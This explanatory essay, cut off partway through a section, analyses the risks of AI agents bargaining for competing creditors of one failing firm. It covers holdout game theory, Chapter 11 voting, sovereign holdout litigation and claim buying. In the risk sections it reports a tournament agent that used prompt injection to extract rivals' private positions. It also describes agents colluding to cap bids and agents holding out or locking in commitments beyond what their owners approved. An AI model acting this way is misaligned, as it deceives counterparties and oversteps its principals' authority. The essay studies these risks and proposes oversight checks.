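# Risks when AI agents negotiate for opposing creditors in the same dispute

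## Why creditors of one debtor bargain against each other, and what an AI agent would do for them

When a company cannot pay all its debts, its creditors have to settle who takes the loss. They bargain with the company and with each other, mostly through lawyers and financial advisers. Since about 2022, some large companies have handed their simpler negotiations, chiefly with suppliers, to AI agents. These are programs built on a large language model that read the other side's messages, write replies and make offers. There is no technical barrier to every creditor of a failing company using such an agent in the dispute. The risks would depend a good deal on how these disputes already work when people conduct them.

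### Three creditors and 70 to share

A claim is a creditor's right to be paid a stated amount by the debtor. Claims are ranked. Secured creditors, who can take particular assets if the debtor defaults, generally come first, then unsecured creditors to whom the law gives priority, then general unsecured creditors, and shareholders last. Creditors of the same rank normally share pro rata, or in proportion to what the debtor owes each.

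Suppose a firm owes $45 million to A, a large investment fund, $35 million to B, a bank, and $20 million to C, a small supplier with unpaid invoices. All three debts are unsecured and rank equally. The firm is worth $70 million if it restructures its debts and keeps trading, but its assets would fetch $40 million if it closed and sold them. Under equal treatment, each creditor would recover 70 cents on the dollar in a restructuring and 40 cents in a liquidation.

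| Creditor | Claim | Share of 70 if restructured | Share of 40 if liquidated | Gain from restructuring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a large fund | 45 | 31.5 | 18 | 13.5 |
| B, a bank | 35 | 24.5 | 14 | 10.5 |
| C, a small supplier | 20 | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 40 | 30 |

All three creditors want the firm to survive, because the surplus of 30 exists only if it does, and they each lose their share if talks collapse. They are also rivals, because they have only 70 to divide, and every cent more for C comes out of what A and B receive. C also has a lot at stake. It gets 8 in a liquidation, 14 under equal treatment and 20 if it somehow wins full payment. For a small supplier, that difference could determine whether it stays in business.

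Suppose the three first try a workout, a restructuring that the parties agree to out of court. A workout avoids much of the cost of bankruptcy proceedings and allows terms that bankruptcy law would forbid (Eidenmüller and Mayer, 2026, *The Corporate Restructuring Machine*). But it is a contract, so C can decline to sign. If A and B go ahead anyway and the firm pays C its full 20, that leaves 50 for A and B's combined claims of 80, or 62.5 cents on the dollar. A gets 28.1 instead of 31.5, and B gets 21.9 instead of 24.5. Both amounts are still far above their liquidation values of 18 and 14, so A and B may well put up with it. C is then a holdout, a creditor that refuses a restructuring others accept in order to get more than they do.

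A or B could also insist on full payment and get it, but only if no other creditor does the same. If A and C both insist, they take 65 and leave 5 for B, who would rather liquidate and collect 14.

Eidenmüller and Mayer call the situation a multi-party prisoners' dilemma, in which refusing a deal is each creditor's best move whatever the others do. That seems right for a company with hundreds of small bondholders, where no single refusal blocks the deal. With three large creditors it looks more like a game of chicken, in which a creditor who refuses gains if the other two give way, but everyone loses if one of them also refuses. A milder version of the problem, which the same article describes as free riding, is that each creditor would prefer somebody else to spend the time and fees needed to work out a deal.

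Banks once managed this conflict through the London Approach. In the 1980s and 1990s, the banks lending to a troubled British company would agree to a standstill, a period in which none of them would press for payment, while a lead bank negotiated for the group. The Bank of England policed the arrangement, partly through informal meetings with uncooperative banks. Eidenmüller and Mayer trace its decline to lenders becoming more numerous and varied, and trading their claims. A fund that bought its claim recently and plans to sell it within months has much less reason to worry about the Bank of England's disapproval.

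### What a vote changes

Chapter 11, the US court procedure for reorganising a debtor, allows a plan to go ahead without some holdouts' signatures. U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*, the federal judiciary's guide, describes the steps. Filing halts most attempts to collect, and the debtor's managers usually go on running the business. For the first 120 days only the debtor may propose a plan, and the court can extend that period to as much as 18 months. A committee, ordinarily drawn from the creditors with the seven largest unsecured claims, consults with the debtor and helps shape the plan. Once the court approves the debtor's disclosure statement, the debtor sends it to the creditors, who vote on the plan by class.

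A class accepts the plan if the creditors in favour hold at least two thirds by amount, and more than half by number, of the claims voted. Creditors who don't vote count neither for nor against the plan, because the statute counts only claims whose holders "have accepted or rejected such plan" (Justia's *2010 US Code*, 2010). The law firm guide by Wright, Ramsey and colleagues (2025), in *Insolvency 2025*, gives the same rule.

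If the vote passes, it binds the creditors in the class who voted against it. The American Bankruptcy Institute calls this the linchpin of Chapter 11 because nobody can bind dissenting creditors outside bankruptcy.

In the example, A with 45% and B with 35% each hold more than a third, which gives each a blocking position, a holding large enough to defeat the vote. C, with 20%, does not have one. A and B together carry the class, with 80% of the amount and two of the three claims, and C is bound by the result. A and C together reach only 65% and fail. C therefore has little power in this vote, though it had real power in the workout.

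That assumes everybody votes. If B's ballot never arrives, the claims voted total 65. A holds 69% of that amount, which is enough, but approval also requires more than half of the voters, and A is only one of two, so C has a veto.

A court can impose a plan on a class that rejected it, but Wright and colleagues note that at least one class of outside creditors whose rights the plan cuts must have accepted it. The firm in this example has only one class, so if that class votes no, the court cannot impose the plan.

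Chapter 11 also protects creditors who are outvoted. According to the National Law Review, before a court confirms a plan, it must find that creditors will receive at least as much as they would in a liquidation, which for C is 8. The Bankruptcy Code further requires a plan to treat claims in the same class alike, unless a holder agrees to worse treatment. This exception matters when a creditor delegates negotiation, because an agent with authority to agree for the creditor can accept worse treatment.

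Ranking can set creditors against each other even when nobody is holding out. Suppose instead that A has security over all the firm's assets. Liquidation then pays A 40 of its 45 and pays B and C nothing, while restructuring pays A in full and leaves 25 for the other two. A gains only 5 from keeping the firm alive, compared with 25 for B and C together, so A will probably be in more of a hurry to sell the assets.

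A similar conflict arose at the label maker Multi-Color in early 2026. According to ION Analytics' *Distressed companies brace for tougher talks as investors harden bargaining posture*, secured creditors favoured a full restructuring in court, while unsecured bondholders pushed for a liability management exercise, an out-of-court deal that uses gaps in debt contracts to rearrange debts. The company chose bankruptcy, and the unsecured bonds fell by more than 40 cents per dollar of face value.

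Bargaining among these creditors differs from a sale between one buyer and one seller in three ways. First, C's fallback depends on what A and B do next: 20 if they go ahead and pay C off, 8 if they give up, and something in between if they file for Chapter 11 and outvote C. When a sale falls through, each side keeps what it had, whatever the other does next. Second, two of the creditors can make a deal at the third's expense. If A and B could hold C down to its liquidation value, they would have 62 to share instead of 56. Third, claims can be sold, so a party can be replaced during the talks. An agent can bargain well over the price of a bicycle without having dealt with any of these problems.

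### What a negotiating agent does

A negotiating agent is an AI system that makes, answers or accepts offers for a principal, the person or firm it represents. *Project Deal* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the clearest public description of such agents at work. In December 2025 the company ran a week-long experimental market in which agents bought and sold the personal belongings of 69 of its employees.

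Claude interviewed each employee for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became custom standing instructions for that employee's agent. The agents then met in a Slack channel, where software picked them in random order, and each could post an item, make an offer or close a deal on its turn. No one had to approve these actions. In the market that was run for real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods. Anthropic added in a footnote that it did not think people should deploy agents like this in the real world.

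An agent for C would go through much the same stages, with more at stake in each. It would start with instructions from C's owner, who might tell it to get at least 12 in total, to prefer cash soon over more cash later, and to keep the customer if possible. In *Project Deal*, the numbers in the instructions seem to have mattered more than the tone. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from their higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking prices, Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of telling an agent to be tough.

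C's agent also needs private data, including the invoices and some idea of C's walk-away point, the worst terms C should accept given what it would get without a deal. It may also hold more sensitive facts, such as that C cannot meet its own payroll in March. A human adviser would hold the same facts, but a language model receives its principal's instructions, the confidential file and whatever A's side sends as text, and it does not separate these perfectly. This allows prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a message or document and the agent mistakes it for an instruction.

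C's agent would next have to evaluate offers, which are seldom a single number in a restructuring. It might have to compare 13 in cash now with 16 over three years, or with new shares that nobody can value with much confidence. Meanwhile, the agents for A and B might be exchanging drafts that C never sees.

The last element is authority to accept, over which the principal has the most choice. An agent can draft replies for a person to send, accept anything within set limits, or close deals on its own judgement, as the *Project Deal* agents did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, emphasises that once a firm authorises agents to close, their offers, concessions and acceptances directly fix the contract terms, and systematic errors spread across every negotiation the firm has automated.

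That study compares agents with the outcome game theory predicts for ideal bargainers, rather than with how people haggle, and distinguishes several kinds of failure. An agent can give up value to its counterparty, as C's agent would by taking 11 when 14 was available. It can destroy value by delay. In a restructuring, the firm runs out of cash while the agents exchange drafts, and the 70 falls towards 40. Or it can accept a deal worse than no deal, which for C would be anything under 8 when the alternative was liquidation.

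### What companies had delegated by late 2026

Delegation has gone furthest in supplier contracts. Walmart began with a chatbot from Pactum, a Californian company. According to ProcureCon Supply Chain, the three-month pilot involved 89 suppliers and five Walmart buyers. The chatbot closed deals with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%. The financial results were modest. Eidenmüller and Mayer report average savings of 1.5% on the spending under negotiation and an extension of payment terms to an average of 35 days. The chatbot followed structured scripts, seeking early-payment discounts or more time to pay. In return, it could offer suppliers 30, 60 or 90 days' written notice before Walmart ended the contract.

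The numbers grew after that, though they come from the vendor, Pactum. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* gives figures of 2,000 suppliers in simultaneous negotiation and average savings of 3%. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were all running AI negotiators at scale, with binding terms. Most of this is work that nobody was doing before. Even a favourable interview about Pactum in Procurement Magazine (2026) left strategic suppliers and major contracts to human judgement, and stressed the many suppliers that companies had never had the staff to negotiate with. Eidenmüller and Mayer describe the Walmart setting as "two parties, one issue", whereas a restructuring with three creditors has four parties, counting the debtor, and many issues.

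Agents have also negotiated with other agents. In November 2023 Luminance, a British company, showed its software negotiating a non-disclosure agreement on behalf of both sides. In June 2026 two companies, ClawBank and Shodai, announced that their agents had negotiated, signed and executed a contract with no human involvement (iProfesional, *Por primera vez, agentes de IA negociaron y firmaron un contrato*, 2026). In the United States, consumers' personal agents search bank statements and then haggle with insurers and telecoms companies (Loupia, *Les agents IA qui négocient vos factures pourraient coûter des milliards*, 2026). Each of these negotiations is between two parties.

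AI has started to handle parts of consumer loan workouts. PYMNTS's *What Happens When a Borrower Tells AI 'Still Too Much'?* (2 December 2026) describes systems that arrange payments under the lender's rules or help borrowers choose a hardship programme, with staff reviewing cases where the borrower still cannot afford the terms. Each case involves one lender and one borrower. *Everyone is unique* (2026) introduced *DebtBench*, which tested 16 models on debt-collection bargaining with varied simulated borrowers. Most struggled, often conceding too much to reach a superficial agreement.

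The AI tools in use in corporate restructuring also mostly analyse documents and make predictions. CovenantAI finds breaches of loan terms in company filings. Stretto Conductor helps manage bankruptcy cases and related communications. Other tools search and summarise case documents for people with claims. None of these tools makes offers. Eidenmüller and Mayer, who propose a shared AI platform for workouts, wrote in August 2026 that, to the best of their knowledge, no such platform existed.

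As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of AI agents bargaining for several creditors of the same company. It may have happened privately, since restructuring talks are confidential and advisers have little reason to announce that a model drafts their emails. Anyone deciding whether to delegate such a negotiation therefore has to reason by analogy from what human creditors have done to each other and how AI agents have behaved in other settings.

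The closest experiment is a simulation in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026), which gave one borrower eight AI creditors whose claims fell due in four waves over seven rounds. At each due date, a creditor could demand its money or extend the loan by a round. The borrower had little cash at first but held assets that would pay out later, so everyone would do well if enough creditors waited. No one told the agents to cause trouble, but they mostly did not wait. Across seven models, 29 of 35 runs ended in default, 26 of them before the borrower's first assets had matured.

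Fu and colleagues then let the agents make binding commitments. When the borrower could ask creditors to sign a standstill, the number of successful runs rose from 6 of 35 to 22. When the creditors could form a committee instead, 20 of 35 runs succeeded. The effects differed widely between models. The standstill raised the GLM model's successes from zero to five out of five runs but made no difference for DeepSeek.

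This is good evidence that AI creditors can all pull out together and cause the failure of a firm that could have paid them. It is much weaker evidence of how they would divide the 70. The creditors in the simulation never bargained over shares, they could not communicate in the basic version, and all eight in any run used the same model. Fu and colleagues also chose parameters that made failure likely without coordination, so the 83% failure rate is not a forecast for real restructurings.

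### Five risks

If AI agents negotiate for A, B and C, holding out is probably the easiest risk to foresee. An agent told to recover as much as possible will hold out if it takes the instruction literally. If one agent holds out, the others lose a little, but if two hold out and neither gives way, the surplus of 30 is lost.

Someone could also buy influence over the outcome by buying B's claim, which carries a veto. B might sell for between the 14 it would get in a liquidation and the 24.5 it hopes for in a restructuring. Such sales are routine and usually harmless, but the buyer could be a competitor that wants the firm to close, or a fund whose default insurance pays out if it does. The agents for A and C would then keep making reasonable proposals to a buyer that gains from rejecting them all.

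Leaks matter because much of a creditor's bargaining strength comes from what the others don't know. If A learns that C would settle for 9, A will propose roughly 9. PYMNTS reports that in a tournament of over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, led by MIT researchers, one of the high performers used prompt injection to get opposing agents to reveal their private positions.

Collusion is coordination between supposed rivals that harms others and that their principals, the law or the rules of the process do not allow. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes how a purchasing agent told to find the lowest price could agree with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. The same could happen in a debt dispute. Suppose A and an outside fund both want to buy C's claim, and their agents agree that neither will bid above 9. C would see two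 low bids and might mistake them for the market price. This risk is hard to police because creditors have good and often lawful reasons to act together, as the London banks did.

The last risk is that a creditor with a weaker agent or a weaker position will be exploited. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), reviewing earlier experiments, describes AI negotiators as generally capable but easy to exploit through adversarial prompts and persistence, and inclined to concede where a human would hold out. In *Project Deal*, employees whose agents ran on the weaker of two Claude models got worse prices and did not seem to notice. Before launching its own negotiating agents, Anthropic is consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the other side, according to *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026). In the example, C is the most exposed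 creditor, with the smallest claim and very likely the cheapest agent. If that agent agrees to liquidation value, C gives up 6 of the 14 that equal treatment would have paid it.

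## Setting the agent's walk-away point and working out who can hold out

If C's agent settles for liquidation value when 14 was available, the most likely explanation is that nobody gave it a sensible floor, or walk-away point. That point depends on what C would get without a deal, so somebody has to estimate this before the talks start.

Suppose C's adviser thinks that if the workout fails, the firm is equally likely to liquidate or enter Chapter 11. Liquidation would pay C 8 and a Chapter 11 plan would pay about 12 after the extra costs, for an average of 10. Chapter 11 could easily take a year and C would need a lawyer, so the adviser subtracts 1 for the wait and the fees. If the only alternative is no deal, C should accept any offer above 9 and refuse any offer below it.

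Software can help with parts of this. Eidenmüller and Mayer describe models that predict how a bankruptcy court would value a company and the claims on it. They point out that a creditor has to allow for the firm's prospects, the ranking of the claim and the court's errors. The estimate will still be rough, so C's owner would do well to calculate it under both pessimistic and optimistic assumptions, then choose one figure to give the agent. An agent that sets its own walk-away point can also change it during the negotiation in response to what A's side has just sent.

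Adding up the creditors' walk-away points shows whether a deal is possible. If all three creditors expect liquidation, their walk-away points are 18, 14 and 8. These add up to 40, which leaves 30 of the available 70 to divide. If each agent takes full payment as its fallback, the walk-away points add up to 100, and no division of 70 can satisfy all three.

### Why "get as much as you can" leads to holding out

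Full payment is sometimes the right fallback. C gets 9 if nobody makes a deal, but 20 if A and B make a deal without C and pay C in full.

An agent whose only instruction is to maximise C's recovery has to weigh those two possibilities. If it puts the chance that A and B will go ahead without C at *q*, refusing is worth 20*q* + 9(1 − *q*) on average, while signing alongside the others is worth 14. Refusing is worth more once *q* passes 5/11, or about 45%. A and B both lose heavily if the firm closes, so an estimate above 45% is plausible. The agent can decide to refuse from this arithmetic alone, without an aggressive streak or any knowledge of how hedge funds behave.

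The agents for A and B can do it too. The table gives the results for a workout that pays holdouts in full, assuming the firm liquidates if the deal fails.

| Who holds out | A gets | B gets | C gets | Cents on the dollar for those who join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 31.5 | 24.5 | 14 | 70 |
| C alone | 28.1 | 21.9 | 20 | 62.5 |
| B alone | 24.2 | 35 | 10.8 | 53.8 |
| A alone | 45 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 45.5 |
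| Any two, or all three | 18 | 14 | 8 | None: the firm liquidates |

If the holdouts' claims total *H*, the creditors who join have 70 − *H* to share among claims of 100 − *H*. They do better than the 40 cents they would get in liquidation only if (70 − *H*)/(100 − *H*) is more than 0.4, so *H* must be below 50. At exactly 50, they break even. The largest claim is 45, so the deal can survive any one holdout. The smallest pair of claims, B and C, totals 55, so any two holdouts would make it fail.

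A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no party could do better by changing its own choice alone. The firm survives in three of this game's equilibria, each with exactly one holdout. Equal treatment, in which all three creditors sign, is not an equilibrium because each creditor gains by refusing when the other two sign. In the fourth equilibrium, all three refuse and the firm fails. No creditor can rescue it by signing alone, since two holdouts would remain.

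Each agent would do best as the only holdout, but the game doesn't determine which one that should be. The usual solution in game theory has each player refuse with some probability, set so that the others do equally well by signing or refusing. With these numbers, A refuses 73% of the time, B 52% and C 40%, and the firm survives only 42% of the time. On average, A recovers 25.8, B 17.4 and C 9.5, all well below what they would have recovered under equal treatment.

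That benchmark assumes three agents choose at the same moment without talking, and real creditors do talk. But it also assumes all three play perfectly, so buying a cleverer agent doesn't solve the problem. The problem may get worse if all three run on the same model and reason their way to the same refusal.

The limit on holdouts also falls as the firm burns cash. If the restructured firm is worth *V* instead of 70, the limit is (*V* − 40)/0.6. At a value of 60, the limit is 33, so B, with 35, can no longer hold out without destroying the deal. Below 52, C can't either. An agent therefore has to keep recalculating whether it can safely refuse.

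### What patient holdouts have earned

Company workouts are mostly confidential, so the best record of holding out comes from lawsuits against governments. A government can't file for Chapter 11, and no court can bind its dissenting creditors to a plan. It also can't be liquidated, so a creditor can hold out for years without destroying the debtor. Sovereign cases therefore probably make holding out look better than it would be for a company's creditor.

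The classic holdout case is Elliott Associates, an American hedge fund, against Peru. In early 1996 Elliott paid $11.4 million for Peruvian bank debt with a face value of $20.7 million, according to the federal appeals court's 1999 opinion. Peru was restructuring its old bank loans into new bonds, and Elliott declined to take part. It then made the novel argument that the *pari passu* clause, a standard promise that debts will rank equally, barred Peru from paying the creditors who had accepted the restructuring without paying Elliott as well.

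In September 2000, Elliott used this argument to stop an interest payment that Peru was making through the settlement system Euroclear. Peru quickly settled for about $58 million rather than default on all its restructured bonds (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018, *Sovereign defaults in court*). Before legal costs, Elliott received about five times what it had paid for the debt roughly four and a half years earlier.

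The dispute with Argentina took much longer. Argentina defaulted in 2001 and offered creditors an exchange in 2005. NML Capital, a subsidiary of Elliott's management company, refused the offer and filed more than ten separate actions in one New York court alone. Argentina's creditors tried to seize a navy ship, central bank assets and dinosaur fossils on loan to European museums, mostly without success. But the *pari passu* argument succeeded again. In February 2012 the court extended its equal-payment order to everyone who helped process payments on the exchanged bonds, so Argentina could no longer pay the creditors who had accepted the deal while refusing to pay NML.

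After the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, Argentina defaulted in July 2014 on the bonds it had already restructured. It settled in 2016, paying holdouts more than $10 billion, including large amounts of accrued and penalty interest. The Kiel Institute's *Creditor Lawsuits Are Making Debt Crises More Difficult to Resolve* says the dispute lasted 15 years. For part of that time, creditors who had accepted the restructuring went unpaid because others had refused it.

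These cases are famous because the holdouts won so much. Schumacher and colleagues collected 158 disputes brought against 34 governments in American and British courts or in arbitration between 1976 and 2010. The parties settled out of court in 85 of them, and the debtor satisfied a judgment in 10. Creditors failed in 14, another 26 were still pending, and the outcome of 23 is unknown. The researchers could not calculate creditors' returns in most cases because settlement terms are usually secret. One early winner, Allied Bank, beat Costa Rica on appeal in the 1980s but then settled on the same terms as the other banks because the US government pressed it to.

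Holding out in court has nonetheless become much more common. About half of recent debt crises in their data involved lawsuits, against fewer than 10% in the 1980s and early 1990s, and hedge funds brought two thirds of the newer cases. The disputed claims averaged only 3% of the restructured debt, but even a small claim can do a lot of damage. In the Republic of Congo, creditors with less than $500 million of debt blocked the country's oil exports for years.

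Hamilton Reserve Bank's pending suit against Sri Lanka shows how slow and uncertain this can be. The bank, based in St Kitts and Nevis, is seeking $250.19 million of principal and $7.35 million of interest on a $1 billion bond, according to the Daily Mirror's *US court denies SL Govt req to dismiss lawsuit*. It holds slightly more than a quarter of the issue, just enough to defeat a vote that needs 75%.

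Sri Lanka's Ministry of Finance says in *Update on Court Case* that Hamilton sued in June 2022 and soon dropped a *pari passu* claim. Judge Denise Cote paused the case in November 2023. The US government had supported a pause while Sri Lanka restructured, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *District Court Stays Debt Litigation Against Sri Lanka at U.S. Request*. Hemmathagama (2024), in *US court extends stay of Hamilton Reserve-SL case over ISBs*, reported the fourth extension of the pause, to 15 January 2025.

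Since then the two sides have fought over who really owns the bonds. The Morning reported that in April 2025 Judge Cote let Sri Lanka look for evidence that Hamilton holds them for somebody else, which could lead to the case being dismissed. *HRB claims lack of evidence challenging ISB ownership* (Fernando, 2026) reports Hamilton's reply that the search has found nothing and is a delaying tactic.

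*Order issued in favour of SL in HRB dispute* (Fernando, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the judge adopted Sri Lanka's proposed timetable, with the last written arguments due on 29 July. By August, Sri Lanka had agreed terms with creditors holding just under 99% of its external debt, according to government figures in the Daily FT's *Govt. briefs bondholders, says 94% of debt restructured*. No ruling on the claim had been reported by early December, and Hamilton had by then waited more than four years for a judgment.

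New York courts are still willing to enforce old government debts. In October 2026 the federal appeals court there rejected Venezuela's attempt to void nearly $3 billion of defaulted bonds, as reported in Law360's *2nd Circuit Rejects Venezuela's Bid To Void $3B In Bonds*. Some holdouts don't even have to sue. After its 2012 restructuring, Greece chose to pay its holdouts in full, at a cost of €6.4 billion, while the creditors who had accepted the deal took a large loss.

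### The cures, and whom they fail to reach

Greece had collective action clauses in many of those bonds. Such a clause lets a large majority of bondholders accept new terms on behalf of everyone, so dissenters cannot hold out. If A, B and C all held one bond whose clause required 75%, A and B could bind C with their 80%. A and B could each still block the vote, so the clause would prevent only C, the smallest creditor, from holding out.

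Whether C can hold out depends largely on how the clause counts votes. Suppose C's 20 is a separate small bond that C owns entirely. Under a bond-by-bond clause, C alone decides whether its bond is restructured. The euro area's 2013 version requires two thirds of all the debt and half of each bond, so C can block that as well. A single-limb clause takes one vote across all the bonds, so A and B outvote C.

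Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch (2020), in *Restructuring sovereign bonds*, tested the effect of the clauses using 418 bonds from 23 government restructurings. Bonds with the clauses had holdout rates 10 to 20 percentage points lower than comparable bonds without them. The benefit appeared mainly where creditors were losing 30% or more and so had the most reason to refuse.

In Greece's restructuring, more than half of the foreign-law bonds with bond-by-bond clauses missed the required majority. The government had added a single vote across all 75 Greek-law bonds, and these reached full participation. When Fang and colleagues simulated the Argentine, Uruguayan and Greek restructurings with different clauses, only single-limb clauses, which use one vote across all bonds, produced full participation.

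Under the Trust Indenture Act of 1939, a holder of a publicly issued American corporate bond can't lose its right to principal and interest on the due date without its own consent. Outside bankruptcy, then, a majority of bondholders can't vote to cut what a dissenter is owed.

Companies use exit consents to put pressure on creditors who rely on their right to full payment and hold out. The company offers new bonds in exchange for old ones, and each creditor who accepts also votes, before giving up its old bonds, to strip them of their other protections. A holdout keeps the right to full payment, but its bond becomes much less attractive to own.

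*Marblegate* concerned how unattractive a company may make it for noteholders to refuse a restructuring. The secured lenders of Education Management, which ran for-profit colleges, agreed to foreclose on its assets and sell them to a new subsidiary. Noteholders who consented would receive shares in the reorganised business, and those who refused would keep claims on a company with no assets. Marblegate Asset Management refused and won at trial. In January 2017 the federal appeals court in New York overturned that decision by two votes to one. It held that the Trust Indenture Act forbids changing the core payment terms without consent but does not guarantee that there will be anything to collect. An agent that reads only the bond contract could easily miss this and report to its principal that the right to full payment is safe.

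These devices would do little against C in the original example. C holds unpaid invoices, which have no voting clause for A and B to use and no covenants for them to strip out. A and B are unsecured, so they can't foreclose and leave C with a claim against an empty company.

They could set a minimum participation threshold, so that the deal takes effect only if creditors holding a given share of the debt sign. A and B together hold 80%, so any threshold above that makes C's signature essential. C then gets liquidation value if it refuses and 14 if it signs.

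The threshold works only if C believes A and B will enforce it. Once C has refused, A gets 28.1 if it waives the threshold and 18 if it doesn't, and B's choice is much the same. Both would like to waive it, and C's agent can work that out. Requiring every signature also gives each creditor a veto it can charge for, a problem Eidenmüller and Mayer describe in loan contracts, where lenders require unanimous consent to stop each other free riding. C might offer to sign for 17. To prevent that, A and B must be unable to reopen the terms or waive the threshold.

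If all this fails, the dispute can go to Chapter 11, where A and B can outvote C. The cost of going there roughly limits what C can extract. The adviser estimates that a plan would pay about 60 cents on the dollar, which would give A 27, slightly less than the 28.1 it gets by paying C off. If the court process were slightly cheaper, A would do better in Chapter 11 and have no reason to give in to C's threat.

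### What changes when agents do the refusing

An AI agent can make it easier for a creditor to hold out, but only up to a point. Argentina faced 182 lawsuits in a single New York court, and Schumacher and colleagues note that a small number of hedge funds dominate this kind of litigation, presumably because few others can fund or manage a fight that lasts a decade. An agent that reads every draft and answers every proposal removes the burden of managing the fight, which brings the strategy within reach of a supplier like C. But it doesn't supply the money C is waiting for, so it won't help C hold out if C can't meet its payroll in March.

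Agents can probably also find pivotal positions quickly, meaning claims whose refusal would change the outcome. A person can do this in a minute for three creditors, but it is tedious for forty bonds under different laws and voting rules, and language models read contracts well. Fang and colleagues found more holdouts in small bonds, foreign-law bonds, bonds with high interest rates and bonds facing bigger losses than others in the same restructuring. Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein (2015), in *What Explains Sovereign Debt Litigation?*, concluded that a simple model predicts lawsuits reasonably well. A debtor can run the same search and fix the weak spots before it makes an offer, so it isn't obvious whether creditors or debtors benefit more.

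Commitment worries me-too bargainers less than it should worry their principals.

An agent that copies a successful holdout's strategy accounts for the reward for refusing first, but may not account for what happens when two creditors refuse at once. If C could prove to A and B that it will never sign, their best response would be to go ahead and pay it off. A human negotiator who claims to have no room to move is hard to believe, since everyone knows they can call their boss. C's owner could instead set the limit in ordinary software outside the language model that blocks any signature below 20, show A and B the code, and give up the ability to change it until after the deadline.

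The commitment helps C only if A and B see it, believe it, and still have time to respond. The agent's own statement that it can't accept less doesn't prove that it can't. A and B will also suspect that C's owner has kept a way to override the software, because the owner will badly want one if they refuse to pay. If B's agent locks in its own refusal the same afternoon, the firm liquidates, even though both owners would have backed down given the chance.

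There is no direct evidence yet of agents making such commitments against each other in a restructuring, and the related evidence is mixed. AI negotiators tend to concede, which suggests that a language model without a hard limit would be bad at holding out. In Fu, Xu and Ren's simulation, however, the AI creditors mostly refused to wait, and a binding standstill often helped. A and B could likewise use software to make a participation threshold impossible to waive, which would remove C's hope of being paid off.

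Cheaper bargaining also makes it easier to buy a holdout's consent. Suppose A and B offer C 16 to sign. They then share 54, or 67.5 cents on the dollar, against 62.5 if they pay C in full. C's fallback is 9, so it should take the 16 unless it thinks its chance of being paid in full by holding out is above 64%. Creditors often skip such deals because the legal fees would exceed the gain. Agents could search for them at little expense. But a payment to one creditor gives the others a reason to ask for the same, and C's price will rise if its agent learns that everyone else has signed.

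Large votes should also get easier. Fang and colleagues measure holdouts as the share of a bond that its owners did not tender, so their figures include both owners who never read the offer and owners who refused it. An agent can contact thousands of small creditors, explain the offer and follow up on missing ballots. Eidenmüller and Mayer expect cheaper negotiation to let workouts include creditors whom companies could not otherwise reach.

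Automation probably helps when a debtor has hundreds of small creditors and the main problem is that many don't respond. It looks more dangerous with three or four large creditors, because each can block the deal and each agent can see that its client might be the one that gets paid in full by holding out.

### What to tell the agent, and how to catch it holding out

Holding out is often lawful and sometimes profitable, so a principal may reasonably choose it. The agent shouldn't make that choice by default. Going by *Project Deal*, "be reasonable" is unlikely to achieve much without numbers. C's owner might write something like this:

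- Refuse anything worth less than 9 in today's money.
- Accept equal treatment, currently 14, if every other creditor of the same rank gets the same cents on the dollar. Bring any offer between 9 and that figure to the owner.
- Don't refuse equal treatment in the hope that the others will go ahead and pay C off. If that looks worthwhile, report the assumed odds and what C would get if they are wrong, and wait for an answer.
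- Make no commitment to refuse that the owner can't cancel the same day.
- Redo the sums whenever a creditor signs, refuses or sells its claim, or the firm's cash forecast changes.

Only the agent and its principal should know the 9. The instruction on equal treatment resembles a norm of the old London Approach, under which a dissenting bank could propose its own plan but could not claim an unreasonable share of the surplus. An owner who wants to hold out should set a date to give up, well before the firm's value falls to the point where a single refusal would end the deal.

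An agent can refuse a bad offer without holding out. If A and B propose 70 cents for themselves and 55 for C, C's agent is right to object. The warning signs of holding out appear when the agent refuses a fair offer. Its counter-offers may drift towards 20, the full claim, without new information about the firm's value. It may keep asking how many others have signed, or try to sign last. It may also raise its demands each time another creditor accepts. A supervisor who sees only the agent's weekly summary could mistake this for diligent bargaining, so the log should record every offer the agent rejected and show the offer's value to C next to the walk-away point.

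An agent can also be tested in a way that a human adviser can't. A copy of the agent gets the same file and the same offer of 14, with one fact changed so that the deal now fails unless C signs. If the copy accepts and the original refused, the original was probably counting on A and B to go ahead without C. The test is worth repeating several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question, and worth running before the deadline, while C's owner can still overrule the agent and sign.

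## Checking who is buying claims and why

C's owner can also leave the talks by selling the claim. Suppose a fund offers 45 cents on the dollar, or 9, which is C's walk-away point. The cash would arrive in time for the March payroll, so C might reasonably accept. A and B would then be negotiating with a creditor they don't know, and whatever they had worked out about C's finances and patience would no longer apply.

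### How a claim changes hands

How a claim is sold and recorded depends on the type of debt. Bonds trade through brokers, and the buyer doesn't have to tell the company. The buyer of a loan is usually listed on a register kept by the bank that administers the loan. But the seller can also stay on the register and pass the payments along under a private contract, so the named lender no longer has money at stake. C would sell its invoices by an ordinary contract and, in Chapter 11, the buyer would file a notice of the transfer with the court.

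Most buyers want roughly what the seller wanted. A fund that pays 9 for C's claim makes 5 if the firm restructures and pays everyone 70 cents on the dollar, and loses 1 if it liquidates. The fund may be easier to deal with than C was, because someone who paid 45 cents can be pleased with 60, while a bank that lent the full dollar may take months to accept the loss.

The buyers that A and B need to identify are those who want something other than a good price for the claim.

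### What 15 buys

Suppose the dispute has moved into Chapter 11, and the fund also persuades B to sell 13.4 of its 35 at the same price. The fund now holds 33.4 of the 100, for which it has paid about 15. A and B together hold 66.6%, less than a tenth of a percentage point short of the two thirds needed to approve a plan. The fund can therefore veto any plan for dividing the 70.

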